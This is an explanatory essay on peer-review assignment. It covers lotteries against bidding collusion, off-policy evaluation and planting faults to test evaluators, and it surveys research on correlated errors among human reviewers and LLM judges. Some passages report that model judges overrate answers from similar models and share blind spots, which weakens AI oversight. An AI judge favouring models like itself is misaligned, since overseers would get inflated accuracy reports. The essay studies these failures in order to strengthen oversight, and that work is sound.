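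The ratings in this comparison are mostly judgements rather than test results, and all four of its authors had helped to design the lottery. But one claim in the lottery's favour has been proved, which is that random display can't achieve a higher expected total score under the same cap if people bid the same way. Suppose each reviewer sees a random half of the papers and can review only those. Every pairing then has at most a 50% chance of occurring, so random display is itself a lottery with a cap of 0.5, and the capped program finds the lottery with the highest expected total score under that cap. Random display does save reviewers from bidding on papers that the draw would then rule out.

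AAAI combined a lottery, a minimum number of bids and a geographic rule in 2022. The combination makes sense because the lottery limits someone who acts alone, and the geographic rule makes it harder for a local group to control a paper's reviews.

### Spreading the probability further

A cap limits each pairing's probability but doesn't control how evenly probability is spread below that limit. Imagine one field with three reviewers and three papers, and another with two of each. Every reviewer is an equally good match for every paper in their own field. The smaller field needs a cap of at least 0.5. Under that cap, the software could give each reviewer in the larger field a one-third chance of each paper, or it could give two reviewers a one-half chance of a paper and the third none. Both options have the same total score, and solvers tend to return the uneven one. Xu, Jecmen and colleagues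 (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, describe this as missing out on randomness that wouldn't lower the total score.

Their remedy, perturbed maximisation, keeps the cap but makes each further bit of probability on the same pairing count for less. One version replaces score × x in the program with:

score × (x − βx²)

With β = 0.1 and scores of 1, a paper shared by three reviewers contributes 3 × (1/3 − 0.1/9), or 0.967. A paper shared by two contributes 2 × (1/2 − 0.1/4), or 0.95, so the even spread now gives the program a higher objective value.

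The formula also sets how much quality the organisers will give up for randomness. Suppose a paper needs one reviewer, the two candidates score 0.9 and 0.85, and neither is in demand elsewhere. With β = 0.1, the first has a 63% chance of being assigned and the second 37%, which lowers the expected score from 0.9 to 0.88. If the second reviewer scored below 0.72, they would have no chance of being assigned unless the cap forced it. The formula alone therefore gives very little protection to a paper with one outstanding match, so organisers still need the cap.

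On bidding data from the 2015 AAMAS conference, Xu and colleagues spread the probability more evenly with no loss of quality and no increase in the highest probability. On the ICLR data they had to let the highest probability rise by 0.02. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS used the version with β = 0.1 in 2024 and 2025.

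Cui and colleagues also add penalties for unwanted combinations of reviewers, and call the result RAMP. They tested it on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers, 22,000 reviewers and four reviews per paper. The last two columns show the number of problems in the final assignment.

| Method | Quality | Pairings with some chance | Running time | Past co-authors on the same paper | Swaps between mutual bidders |
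|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total | 100% | 80,000 | 10 minutes | 163 | 86 |
| AAAI 2021's program | 98.5% | 80,000 | 4.8 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Capped lottery | 99.9% | 103,576 | 10 minutes | 172 | 86 |
| Perturbed maximisation | 98.0% | 779,680 | 29 minutes | 150 | 117 |
| RAMP | 97.4% | 537,266 | 18 minutes | 21 | 1 |

The lotteries seem to reduce match quality very little here, partly because the cap was 0.9, which still lets a colluder succeed nine times out of ten. A cap of 0.5 would reduce it more. The table also shows that randomness alone does nothing about co-authors or swaps.

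Much of RAMP's success in keeping co-authors off the same paper comes from how it draws the assignment. If two co-authors each have a 50% chance of getting a paper and the draws are independent, both get it a quarter of the time. RAMP first searches for cycles that move probability from one co-author to the other, so that one gains the place when the other loses it. In a separate test, searching for these cycles first cut the number of co-author pairs assigned to the same paper from 199 to 26, with no loss of quality and almost no extra time.

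### Partners who can't check on each other

Random assignment may also weaken the agreement between colluders, because it makes it even harder for them to tell whether a partner who wasn't assigned their paper had bid on it. Xing and Brian work out the consequences in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*.

In their simulation, colluders who combined several methods got the intended paper 67% of the time without a lottery. They could then deter cheating by dropping a partner after three to five failures in a row, and they would lose few faithful partners, who fail three times in a row only 3.5% of the time. The lottery cut the success rate to 31%. Colluders would then have to wait for seven failures in a row to keep the risk of losing a faithful partner below 10%, but waiting for more than five makes cheating worthwhile, so no threshold meets both conditions.

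The margin is narrow, however, because colluders who accept a 16% risk of losing a faithful partner could still wait for five failures before dropping one. They could also ask for a screenshot of the bidding page, although a partner could change the bid afterwards. The argument applies mainly to strangers, since old friends may trust each other without checking. Still, organisers who already use a lottery give up nothing more to get this effect. Xing and Brian advise them to publish the cap, because colluders who don't know about the lottery won't realise that an unlucky partner and a dishonest one look the same.

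Jecmen and colleagues also argue for a lottery because it helps protect reviewers' anonymity. If a conference released its scores and software, anyone could rerun an ordinary assignment and see who reviewed each paper. With a cap of 0.5 on the chance of assigning any reviewer to a given paper, they could be at most 50% sure of each name. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) shows that the text of an anonymous review can often help identify the reviewer's own submission, which a lottery cannot prevent.

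### Estimating how another rule would have done

To compare two assignment rules directly, a conference would have to run both, which takes extra reviews or splits the reviewers. Off-policy evaluation uses one set of reviews to estimate how a different rule would have done. It gives more weight to the pairings that the other rule would have chosen more often:

estimated average = sum of (rating × new probability ÷ actual probability) ÷ number of reviews

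Suppose 200 papers each had one reviewer, chosen by a fair lottery between someone with closely related publications and someone who had bid eagerly. The 100 reviewers with related publications rated their own expertise at 4 on average, and the 100 eager bidders rated theirs at 2. A new rule would choose the person with related publications 90% of the time, so ratings from that group get a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and ratings from the eager bidders get 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2.

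Rule actually used: (100 × 4 + 100 × 2) ÷ 200 = 3.0

New rule: (100 × 4 × 1.8 + 100 × 2 × 0.2) ÷ 200 = 3.8

The weights correct for the draw because each pairing enters the data with its actual probability, and multiplying that by the weight gives its probability under the new rule. But rare pairings can make the estimate unstable. If a pairing had a 1% chance and the new rule would give it 50%, its weight is 50, and one unusual rating could change the whole result. Spreading probability more evenly therefore helps with measurement as well as security.

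The method also assumes that a review's quality doesn't depend on which other papers the reviewer got. Someone who has just read four excellent papers may judge a fifth differently, and Saveski and colleagues did not test for this.

### Pairings that could not have occurred

If the actual rule gave a pairing no chance, there are no reviews from that pairing to reweight. In that case, Saveski and colleagues calculate a range for the average instead, using one of three assumptions.

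Suppose ratings run from 1 to 5. The new rule would draw 80% of its reviews from pairings that could have occurred, with an estimated average rating of 4, and 20% from pairings that could not have.

| Assumption about the missing ratings | Missing ratings in this example | Range for the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Manski bounds: they lie somewhere on the scale | 1 to 5 | 3.40 to 4.20 |
| Monotonicity: a pairing with a higher bid, text similarity and subject match gets at least as high a rating | 3 to 5 | 3.80 to 4.20 |
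| Lipschitz smoothness: similar pairings get similar ratings | 3.7 to 4.3 | 3.94 to 4.06 |

In the example for monotonicity, each missing pairing is at least as good on every measure as an observed pairing rated 3. Smoothness means that the difference between two pairings' ratings can't exceed a constant L times the distance between their bids, text similarities and subject matches. With L = 30, a missing pairing at a distance of 0.01 from an observed pairing rated 4 must have a rating between 3.7 and 4.3.

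Neither assumption holds perfectly in the observed ratings. When one observed pairing was at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, its expertise rating was at least as high in 80% of cases at the workshop Saveski and colleagues studied and in 76% at AAAI. They chose values of L that 10%, 5% or 1% of observed comparisons would violate. Most missing pairings were very close to observed ones, so even a large L narrowed the range considerably.

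Some data are also missing because reviewers did not submit their reviews. If a reviewer submitted nothing, Saveski and colleagues assumed that the reason was unrelated to the papers and filled in the average. If a reviewer submitted only some reviews, they used a range of possible values, because the reviewer may have skipped the papers they understood least.

### Text, bids and the cost of randomness

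Saveski and colleagues applied the method to two events that had used the lottery. The first was a 2021 workshop on differential privacy, a way of protecting personal data in statistics. The workshop had 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a cap of 0.5. The second was one stage of AAAI 2022, in which 3,145 senior reviewers covered 8,450 papers, one to each paper, with a cap of 0.52.

The workshop's scores gave equal weight to bids and text similarity. Raising the weight on text to between 75% and 90% would have given significantly higher average expertise, even under the Manski bounds. Above 90%, too many of the new pairings could not have occurred under the workshop's assignment, so the ranges became too wide to be useful.

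AAAI matched reviewers to papers by text similarity and subject keywords, with text given 75% of the weight. Cutting that to 25% or less would probably have lowered reviewers' expertise. Raising it above 75% might have increased expertise slightly, but the Manski bounds were too wide to tell, and the other methods gave mixed results. Giving more weight to positive bids might also have raised expertise slightly. The case for preferring text to bids therefore rests mostly on one workshop with 35 reviewers.

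Randomisation caused little loss of expertise at either event. At AAAI, a cap of 0.6 or more would have raised expertise slightly. At the workshop, rules with a higher cap, or none, gave about the same expertise as the cap of 0.5, even though the lottery had noticeably reduced the total match score. A loss of match score, such as the 9% on the ICLR data, may therefore overstate the loss of expertise. That would fit with how poorly text scores distinguish between two well-qualified reviewers.

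Saveski and colleagues also checked whether their method could detect a bad rule. They compared the assignments with the highest and lowest total scores, using only pairings that the lottery could have produced. At AAAI, average expertise was about 3.48 for the highest-scoring assignment and 3.34 for the lowest, on a scale from 0 to 5. The method can detect differences this small, but the result also suggests that reasonable rules differ little on this measure.

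All of these results concern reviewers' ratings of their own expertise, and nobody measured whether the reviews were correct. The comparison also favours text similarity somewhat, since people who have published on a subject will tend to call themselves experts in it, whether or not they find the errors in a particular paper. A conference can't easily measure correctness, because it has no known right answers to compare the reviews with.

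### A proposal for measuring assignment rules on AI outputs

AI developers can create an answer key by planting errors. The proposed design below combines the lottery with planted errors, and its figures are illustrative.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether to match evaluators by text similarity or by a list of the skills needed to check an output. Specialists take outputs they have verified and put one serious fault into each, such as by removing the creatinine conversion from the antibiotic function. The developer mixes these with sound outputs and ordinary work. The outcome is 1 if the evaluator finds the fault and 0 if not.

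For each planted output, the software flips a coin to choose between the two rules, and that rule picks the evaluator. Planted outputs can safely go to weak matches as well as strong ones because no user depends on the verdict. Conferences can't safely do this with real papers. The developer must keep the faulty outputs away from users and out of training data.

The coin flip lets the developer compare the two rules directly. It also gives every pairing at least half the probability it would have under either rule alone, so when the developer reweights all the data to evaluate one rule, no weight exceeds 2. For instance, suppose text similarity would send the antibiotic function to a programmer 10% of the time and the skills list would do so 90% of the time. The programmer's actual chance is 50%, so that pairing gets a weight of 0.2 (10/50) when evaluating text similarity and 1.8 (90/50)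 when evaluating the skills list.

So that rules devised later can be evaluated, the software could send a tenth of the planted outputs to evaluators drawn at random from the whole pool, each with an equal chance. The estimates would be rough, because some verdicts would count very heavily. In a pool of 20, a person whom neither rule would choose has a 0.5% chance of getting an output, so their verdict would get a weight of 200 when evaluating a new rule that always chose them.

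*What to record.* The developer should save the following for every planted output:

- the probability of every possible pairing at the moment of the draw, including evaluators who were not chosen, and who was free at the time
- the scores behind those probabilities and the version of the software
- the kind of fault, and the skill needed to find it
- the evaluator's first verdict, the fault they identified and the time they took
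- any output that the evaluator skipped, declined or passed to someone else

The assignment probabilities are the easiest item to lose, and the hardest to reconstruct if evaluators' workloads have changed. The record should also show which fault the evaluator named, because someone who rejects the antibiotic function over a harmless variable name has not caught the missing conversion.

*How many outputs to plant.* If a and b are the two rules' catch rates, a standard formula gives the number of faulty outputs needed for each rule:

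number = 7.85 × (a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b)) ÷ (a − b)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one rule catches 80% of faults, the numbers are:

| Catch rate of the other rule | Faulty outputs per rule | Cost for both rules at $60 per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73 | $8,760 |
| 90% | 197 | $23,640 |
| 85% | 903 | $108,360 |
| 82% | 6,037 | $724,440 |

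Most developers could afford to detect a 10-point difference, but not a 2-point one. The formula also treats every verdict as independent, although verdicts from the same person tend to resemble one another. As a rough correction, the developer can multiply the number by:

1 + (verdicts per evaluator − 1) × correlation between verdicts from the same evaluator

With 20 verdicts per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the number of outputs from 197 to 385. Recruiting more evaluators and giving each fewer planted outputs reduces the multiplier.

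Reweighting reduces precision too. If half the verdicts have a weight of 1.8 and half have 0.2, the average squared weight is 1.64, so 328 weighted verdicts give about the same precision as 200 unweighted ones.

The developer needs a similar number of sound outputs to measure each rule's false alarm rate. The skills list might raise the catch rate from 80% to 90% but also raise false alarms from 5% to 15%. If 5% of real outputs are faulty, using the list would then mean catching 5 more faults and rejecting 95 more sound answers in every 1,000 outputs. That would be worthwhile for drug doses if a second check takes little effort, but not for most other outputs.

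## When evaluators make the same mistakes

A lottery can stop evaluators from choosing which outputs they judge, but a second evaluator is useful only if they notice what the first one misses. Two clinicians who trained at the same hospital may both trust whatever clearance value the dosing function returns and approve the antibiotic answer.

Evaluators have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would produce. Agreement alone doesn't reveal this, because competent evaluators also agree whenever they are both right. Suppose two evaluators each answer 90% of accept-or-reject questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 82% of the time. If they agree 95% of the time, they are both wrong on 7.5% of the items, when chance would produce only 1%. For two evaluators with the same error rate m, the error correlation r satisfies:

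share of items both get wrong = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

In this example r is 0.72, on a scale where 0 means the mistakes are independent and 1 means they are identical. Calculating r requires items with known answers, because without them a shared mistake looks the same as correct agreement.

### What shared mistakes cost

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If the three always give the same verdict, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

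Most panels fall between these extremes. When a developer averages scores from n judges who are equally accurate and have error correlation r, the variance of the average error is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be with independent judges. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation, r, can never raise that number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

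The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for majority votes. Suppose three judges are right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. They never communicate, but their errors have a correlation of 0.14 because they all do worse on the hard items, and the majority is right 85.6% of the time. If the same correlation came instead from the judges giving identical verdicts on a random 14% of items, the majority would be right 88.3% of the time.

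Majority voting can even do worse than a single evaluator on items that most evaluators get wrong. If each of three clinicians has a 20% chance of noticing the missing unit conversion, a majority notices it only 10% of the time. Rejecting the answer when any one of them objects raises the chance of catching the error to 49%.

### How matching brings similar evaluators together

Assignment software can create this problem when it fills every place on a paper with the reviewers with the highest affinity scores. Those reviewers tend to write about the same things in the same words, and many of them have worked together. For the antibiotic answer, the three best matches might be a professor and two former students who all learned the same dosing rules.

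In a rerun of the AAAI 2021 assignment with four reviewers per paper, the previous year's method assigned 509 pairs of past co-authors to review the same paper. The new software produced 118 such pairs with its diversity rules. Without them, it would have produced about 990, judging from the percentages that Leyton-Brown and colleagues report.

The co-author rule uses a network that links any two researchers who have published together. The software subtracted 0.3 from the total score when two co-authors were assigned to the same paper, and 0.2 when two assigned reviewers had a co-author in common. Suppose the two best reviewers for a paper score 0.90 and 0.85 but have written together. Their combined value is 1.75 − 0.30 = 1.45. Replacing the second with a reviewer who scores 0.60 and has neither link to the first gives 1.50, so the software would make the change. If the best unlinked reviewer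 scored only 0.50, the total would be 1.40, and the software would keep the co-authors.

The regional rule divided the world into five regions and added 0.1 for each region represented among a paper's reviewers. It reduced the number of papers whose reviewers shared a region by 24%.

On its own, the co-author rule lowered the average match score by 1.17%, and the regional rule lowered it by 0.85%. The co-author rule was also the main reason the program took 52 hours to run. There were too many possible co-author pairs to include at once, so the software first solved the problem without the rule, then added penalties for the co-authors it had assigned together and solved it again. The first of ten rounds took 0.9 hours.

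These drawbacks are small, but the benefit is unproven. The organisers wanted intellectually diverse reviewers and fewer opportunities for collusion, so they looked at co-authorship and region, but they didn't measure whether reviewers made the same mistakes. Co-authorship and region may be poor guides to that, since past co-authors may disagree about a paper, and strangers on different continents may have learned the same bad habit from the same textbook.

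### Committees that disagree and share a bias

Peer reviewers often seem to judge the same paper differently. NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and the committees often reached different decisions. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as program chairs, analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

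| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same figure if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Some of these papers were close calls. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16.0% if near misses, such as a borderline acceptance and a rejection, are counted as consistent. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates two committees using ordinary reviews from the ICLR conference. With three reviewers per paper, its 2021 result matches the NeurIPS figure.

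Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into a part that all the paper's reviewers share (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's individual opinion (1.27). After the correction for leniency, individual opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

The shared half reflects both the paper's real merit and any bias the reviewers have in common, and scores alone can't separate the two. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that both accept papers based on their number of references would make consistent but wrong decisions.

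Noise and shared bias can exist in the same review process. Suppose a paper deserves a 7, every reviewer takes off a point because the method is unfamiliar, and individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. The average of three reviewers centres on 6 with a standard deviation of 0.87. With twelve reviewers, it still centres on 6, but the standard deviation falls to 0.43. Adding reviewers makes the average more consistent but doesn't move its centre closer to 7. Boudreau and colleagues found that both close and distant grant reviewers penalised novelty, which could be a bias of this kind.

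Reviewers on the same committee may also agree partly because of the committee itself. If the 2014 variances are right, the average scores of three reviewers on each committee should correlate at about 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Discussion is one possible reason, since it can bring reviewers closer to one another without bringing them closer to the other committee. In 2021 the correlation between committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after the initial reviews. On 24 of the 2021 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

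The ethics flags are the closest thing in these experiments to safety oversight. One 2021 committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Some flags were probably unnecessary. Still, either committee alone would have missed about half of the 42 papers that at least one of them flagged.

### Model judges with the same blind spots

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so they are not fully independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

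Tempting wrong options probably explain some of this overlap, and they would mislead people too. But the overlap also depended on which models were compared. On the larger leaderboard, it was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for two with the same basic architecture. More accurate models overlapped more, even after adjusting for company, architecture and size.

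Shared mistakes distort grading because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this more closely with a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

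similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are independent and each answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, they both choose the right option 64% of the time and the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If two models with the same accuracy actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

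Nine model judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After adjustment for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small model got 41% of the multiple-choice versions right and Llama got 51%. Self-preference may therefore be one case of a wider preference for similar models.

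Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes were more alike among the more capable ones. The study did not establish why, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, developers are losing independent judges just as models' errors become harder for people to find.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the value of a mixed panel by having nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 items in each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers.

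| Test | Majority of nine | Best single model | Predicted if independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

Even when all nine models agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual performance and the performance predicted if errors were independent, except for one unstable method that improved results on one test and worsened them on another.

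Kohli estimates that comparable panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the first three tests. That comparison favours people because the majority vote of 100 human annotators defined the right answer, so a mistake most people make isn't counted as a mistake. RewardBench avoids this problem because it has fixed answers, but Kohli gives no human figure for it. The prediction for independent judges also uses disagreement among people to adjust for difficulty, which may miss items that are hard only for models.

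Choosing models from different companies only partly reduces shared mistakes. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average error correlation was only 0.05 higher within families than across them, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check product labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge.

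### Reviews written with the same models

People who consult the same model can end up making the same mistakes. Suppose three clinicians, working independently, are each right 80% of the time, and so is a chatbot. Now suppose each clinician has a 50% chance of copying the chatbot on any answer. Half of the time, at least two of them copy it, so its answer becomes the majority answer. Overall, the majority's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 84.8%, which removes half the benefit of having three people instead of one.

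*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) found signs of substantial AI modification in peer reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT's release, but not in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025), which includes the same study, estimates that 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four conferences was substantially modified by AI. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in those whose reviewers reported low confidence.

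A detector labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as fully AI-generated. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used text embeddings to compare these reviews across different papers. Average similarity was slightly higher among the AI-generated reviews (0.486) than among the rest (0.467). The difference was larger when the researchers had AI systems review 60 of the papers. The AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the conference's own reviews.

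Embeddings mix wording with content, so two reviews can look alike because they share a style. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, avoids much of this confusion by using a language model to list the criticisms in each review and match those that describe the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. This overlap rose at ICLR from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The average review listed slightly more problems (7.3, up from 7.2), but a third review added, on average, only 5.46 that were not in the first two, down from 6.12.

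AI use seems to explain part of the rise. Across the two years, two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more when a detector flagged both as AI-written or AI-edited than when it flagged neither. When Gusev had a model rewrite older human reviews without changing their content, overlap rose by less than one percentage point, so style explains only a little of the difference. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because the detector misses some AI use.

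Two reviewers may name the same problem because it is real and serious, and Gusev did not check which criticisms were right, so more overlap does not prove more shared mistakes. The fall in new problems is more worrying, because a conference asks for a third review mainly to learn what the first two left out. Discussion of originality may be part of what is disappearing. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) reports that ICLR reviews written with AI help discussed originality noticeably less often than other reviews did.

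### Copies, complements and specialists

A developer with answer keys can test whether another judge would add anything before paying to run it on every output. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) sorts judges by what they add to the existing panel. A copy adds almost nothing, a complement improves verdicts across all items, and a specialist helps mainly on one identifiable group of items, such as answers that contain code.

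The method predicts how likely an output is to be sound from the panel's verdicts, and measures the average squared error of that prediction. A new judge's gain is the reduction in error:

gain = error with the current panel − error with the new judge added

Suppose 80% of the outputs that the current panel accepts are sound. If we predict 0.8 for each of them, the mean squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Now suppose a new judge splits these outputs into two equal groups, of which 95% and 65% are sound. Predicting 0.95 for the first group and 0.65 for the second gives errors of 0.0475 and 0.2275. Their average is 0.1375, so the new judge reduces the error by 0.0225. A copy of the panel would accept all of these outputs, so adding it would leave the error at 0.16, however accurate the copy is on its own.

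The developer builds the panel from outputs with known answers, using one part to fit the predictions, another to measure gains and a third for the final test:

1. Start with no judges. Add the one with the largest gain after subtracting a charge for its cost, provided the result is above a threshold, which Zhu and colleagues usually set at 0.005.
2. Repeat until no remaining judge passes the threshold. These judges see every output.
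3. For each group of outputs, repeat the search with that panel already in place. Any judge added here is a specialist and sees only that group.

The software must be able to identify an output's group before it calls the specialist, so the group for the antibiotic answer could be "contains code" but not "contains a coding fault".

On LLMBar, which asks judges which of two answers follows an instruction better, this method was right 73.3% of the time with an average of 3.5 judges per item. A flat panel of all seven was right 66.9% of the time, and the best single judge 68.2%. The flat panel's result partly reflects how it combined the verdicts. It made a separate prediction for every pattern of seven verdicts, and many patterns appear too rarely for a reliable estimate. Other ways of combining all the judges did better, as the prediction errors show:

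| Benchmark | Best single judge | Selected judges | Judges per item | All judges, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 0.218 | 0.188 | 3.5 | 0.180 |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 0.118 | 0.109 | 2.3 | 0.107 |
| RewardBench (better of two answers) | 0.031 | 0.029 | 1.8 | 0.020 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.073 | 0.068 | 1.7 | 0.054 |
| Arena100K (user preferences) | 0.232 | 0.232 | 1.0 | 0.229 |

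Calling every judge had the lowest error on all five benchmarks. The advantage was tiny on JailbreakBench but substantial on RewardBench and MATH-500, where a developer who can afford all the judges should use them. The method's main benefit is therefore nearly the same accuracy at a lower cost on some tasks. It is also robust to duplicate judges. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar pool, the method selected the same panel, while the error of a method that weights all judges by their estimated reliability rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

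The labels "copy" and "specialist" are not very stable. When the method had half as many known answers, accuracy on LLMBar hardly changed, but the method chose a largely different set of judges. A developer should therefore not conclude much about a judge from one run. Most of the judges were small models, so the results may differ for the strongest current ones.

### Does diversity dilute expertise?

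Adding an independent evaluator who knows less than the experts sometimes makes the group's verdict less accurate. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two more people, and the majority decides. If all three are experts with partly correlated errors, we assume they sometimes all give the same verdict and otherwise judge independently.

| Panel | Majority is right |
|---|---|
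| Three experts with identical errors | 90.0% |
| Three experts with error correlation 0.8 | 91.4% |
| Three experts with error correlation 0.4 | 94.3% |
| One expert and two independent people who are right 80% of the time | 92.8% |
| One expert and two independent people who are right 70% of the time | 86.8% |

Adding the two less expert people improves on the expert alone only if each of them is right more than 75% of the time. Adding them is better than adding two more experts only if the correlation between the experts' errors is above about 0.6. At the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found among models on MNLI, adding more experts would be better.

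Weaker evaluators are more useful when the developer rejects an output if any evaluator finds a fault. Suppose two experts each miss 10% of faults, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Together they would miss 5.5% of faults. Replacing the second expert with an independent outsider who catches only 70% of faults would lower that to 3%, and any independent outsider who catches more than 45% would be an improvement.

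False alarms can cancel out this advantage. If each expert rejects 2% of sound outputs and the outsider rejects 10%, then among 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty, choosing the outsider catches about one more faulty output but rejects about 84 more sound ones. Asking the outsider a narrower question, such as whether the function converts units correctly, should reduce the false alarms.

Weak judges can also improve estimates of confidence. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared the five most accurate judges with full panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks. For each panel, software used known answers to weight the judges and convert their verdicts into calibrated probabilities. The five-judge panels did 19% to 123% worse on a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A weak judge's disagreement can mark an item as difficult, and a judge that is reliably wrong is useful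 once the software reverses its verdicts. When the probabilities were not calibrated, removing weak judges could improve accuracy. Large panels are therefore most useful for deciding which outputs to pass to a person, and only if the developer has enough known answers to calibrate them.

Developers can measure error correlations directly by planting faults, but they need to plant many. If two evaluators each miss 10% of 100 planted faults, the number they both miss should be about 1 if their errors are independent, 3 if the correlation is 0.2, and 5 or 6 if it is 0.5. One hundred faults will therefore usually reveal a strong correlation but not a weak one. Once the estimates are good enough, the assignment software can penalise pairing evaluators who miss the same faults, as AAAI penalised pairing co-authors. Until then, developers have to rely on rougher signs, such as who trained the evaluators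 and which chatbot they consult.
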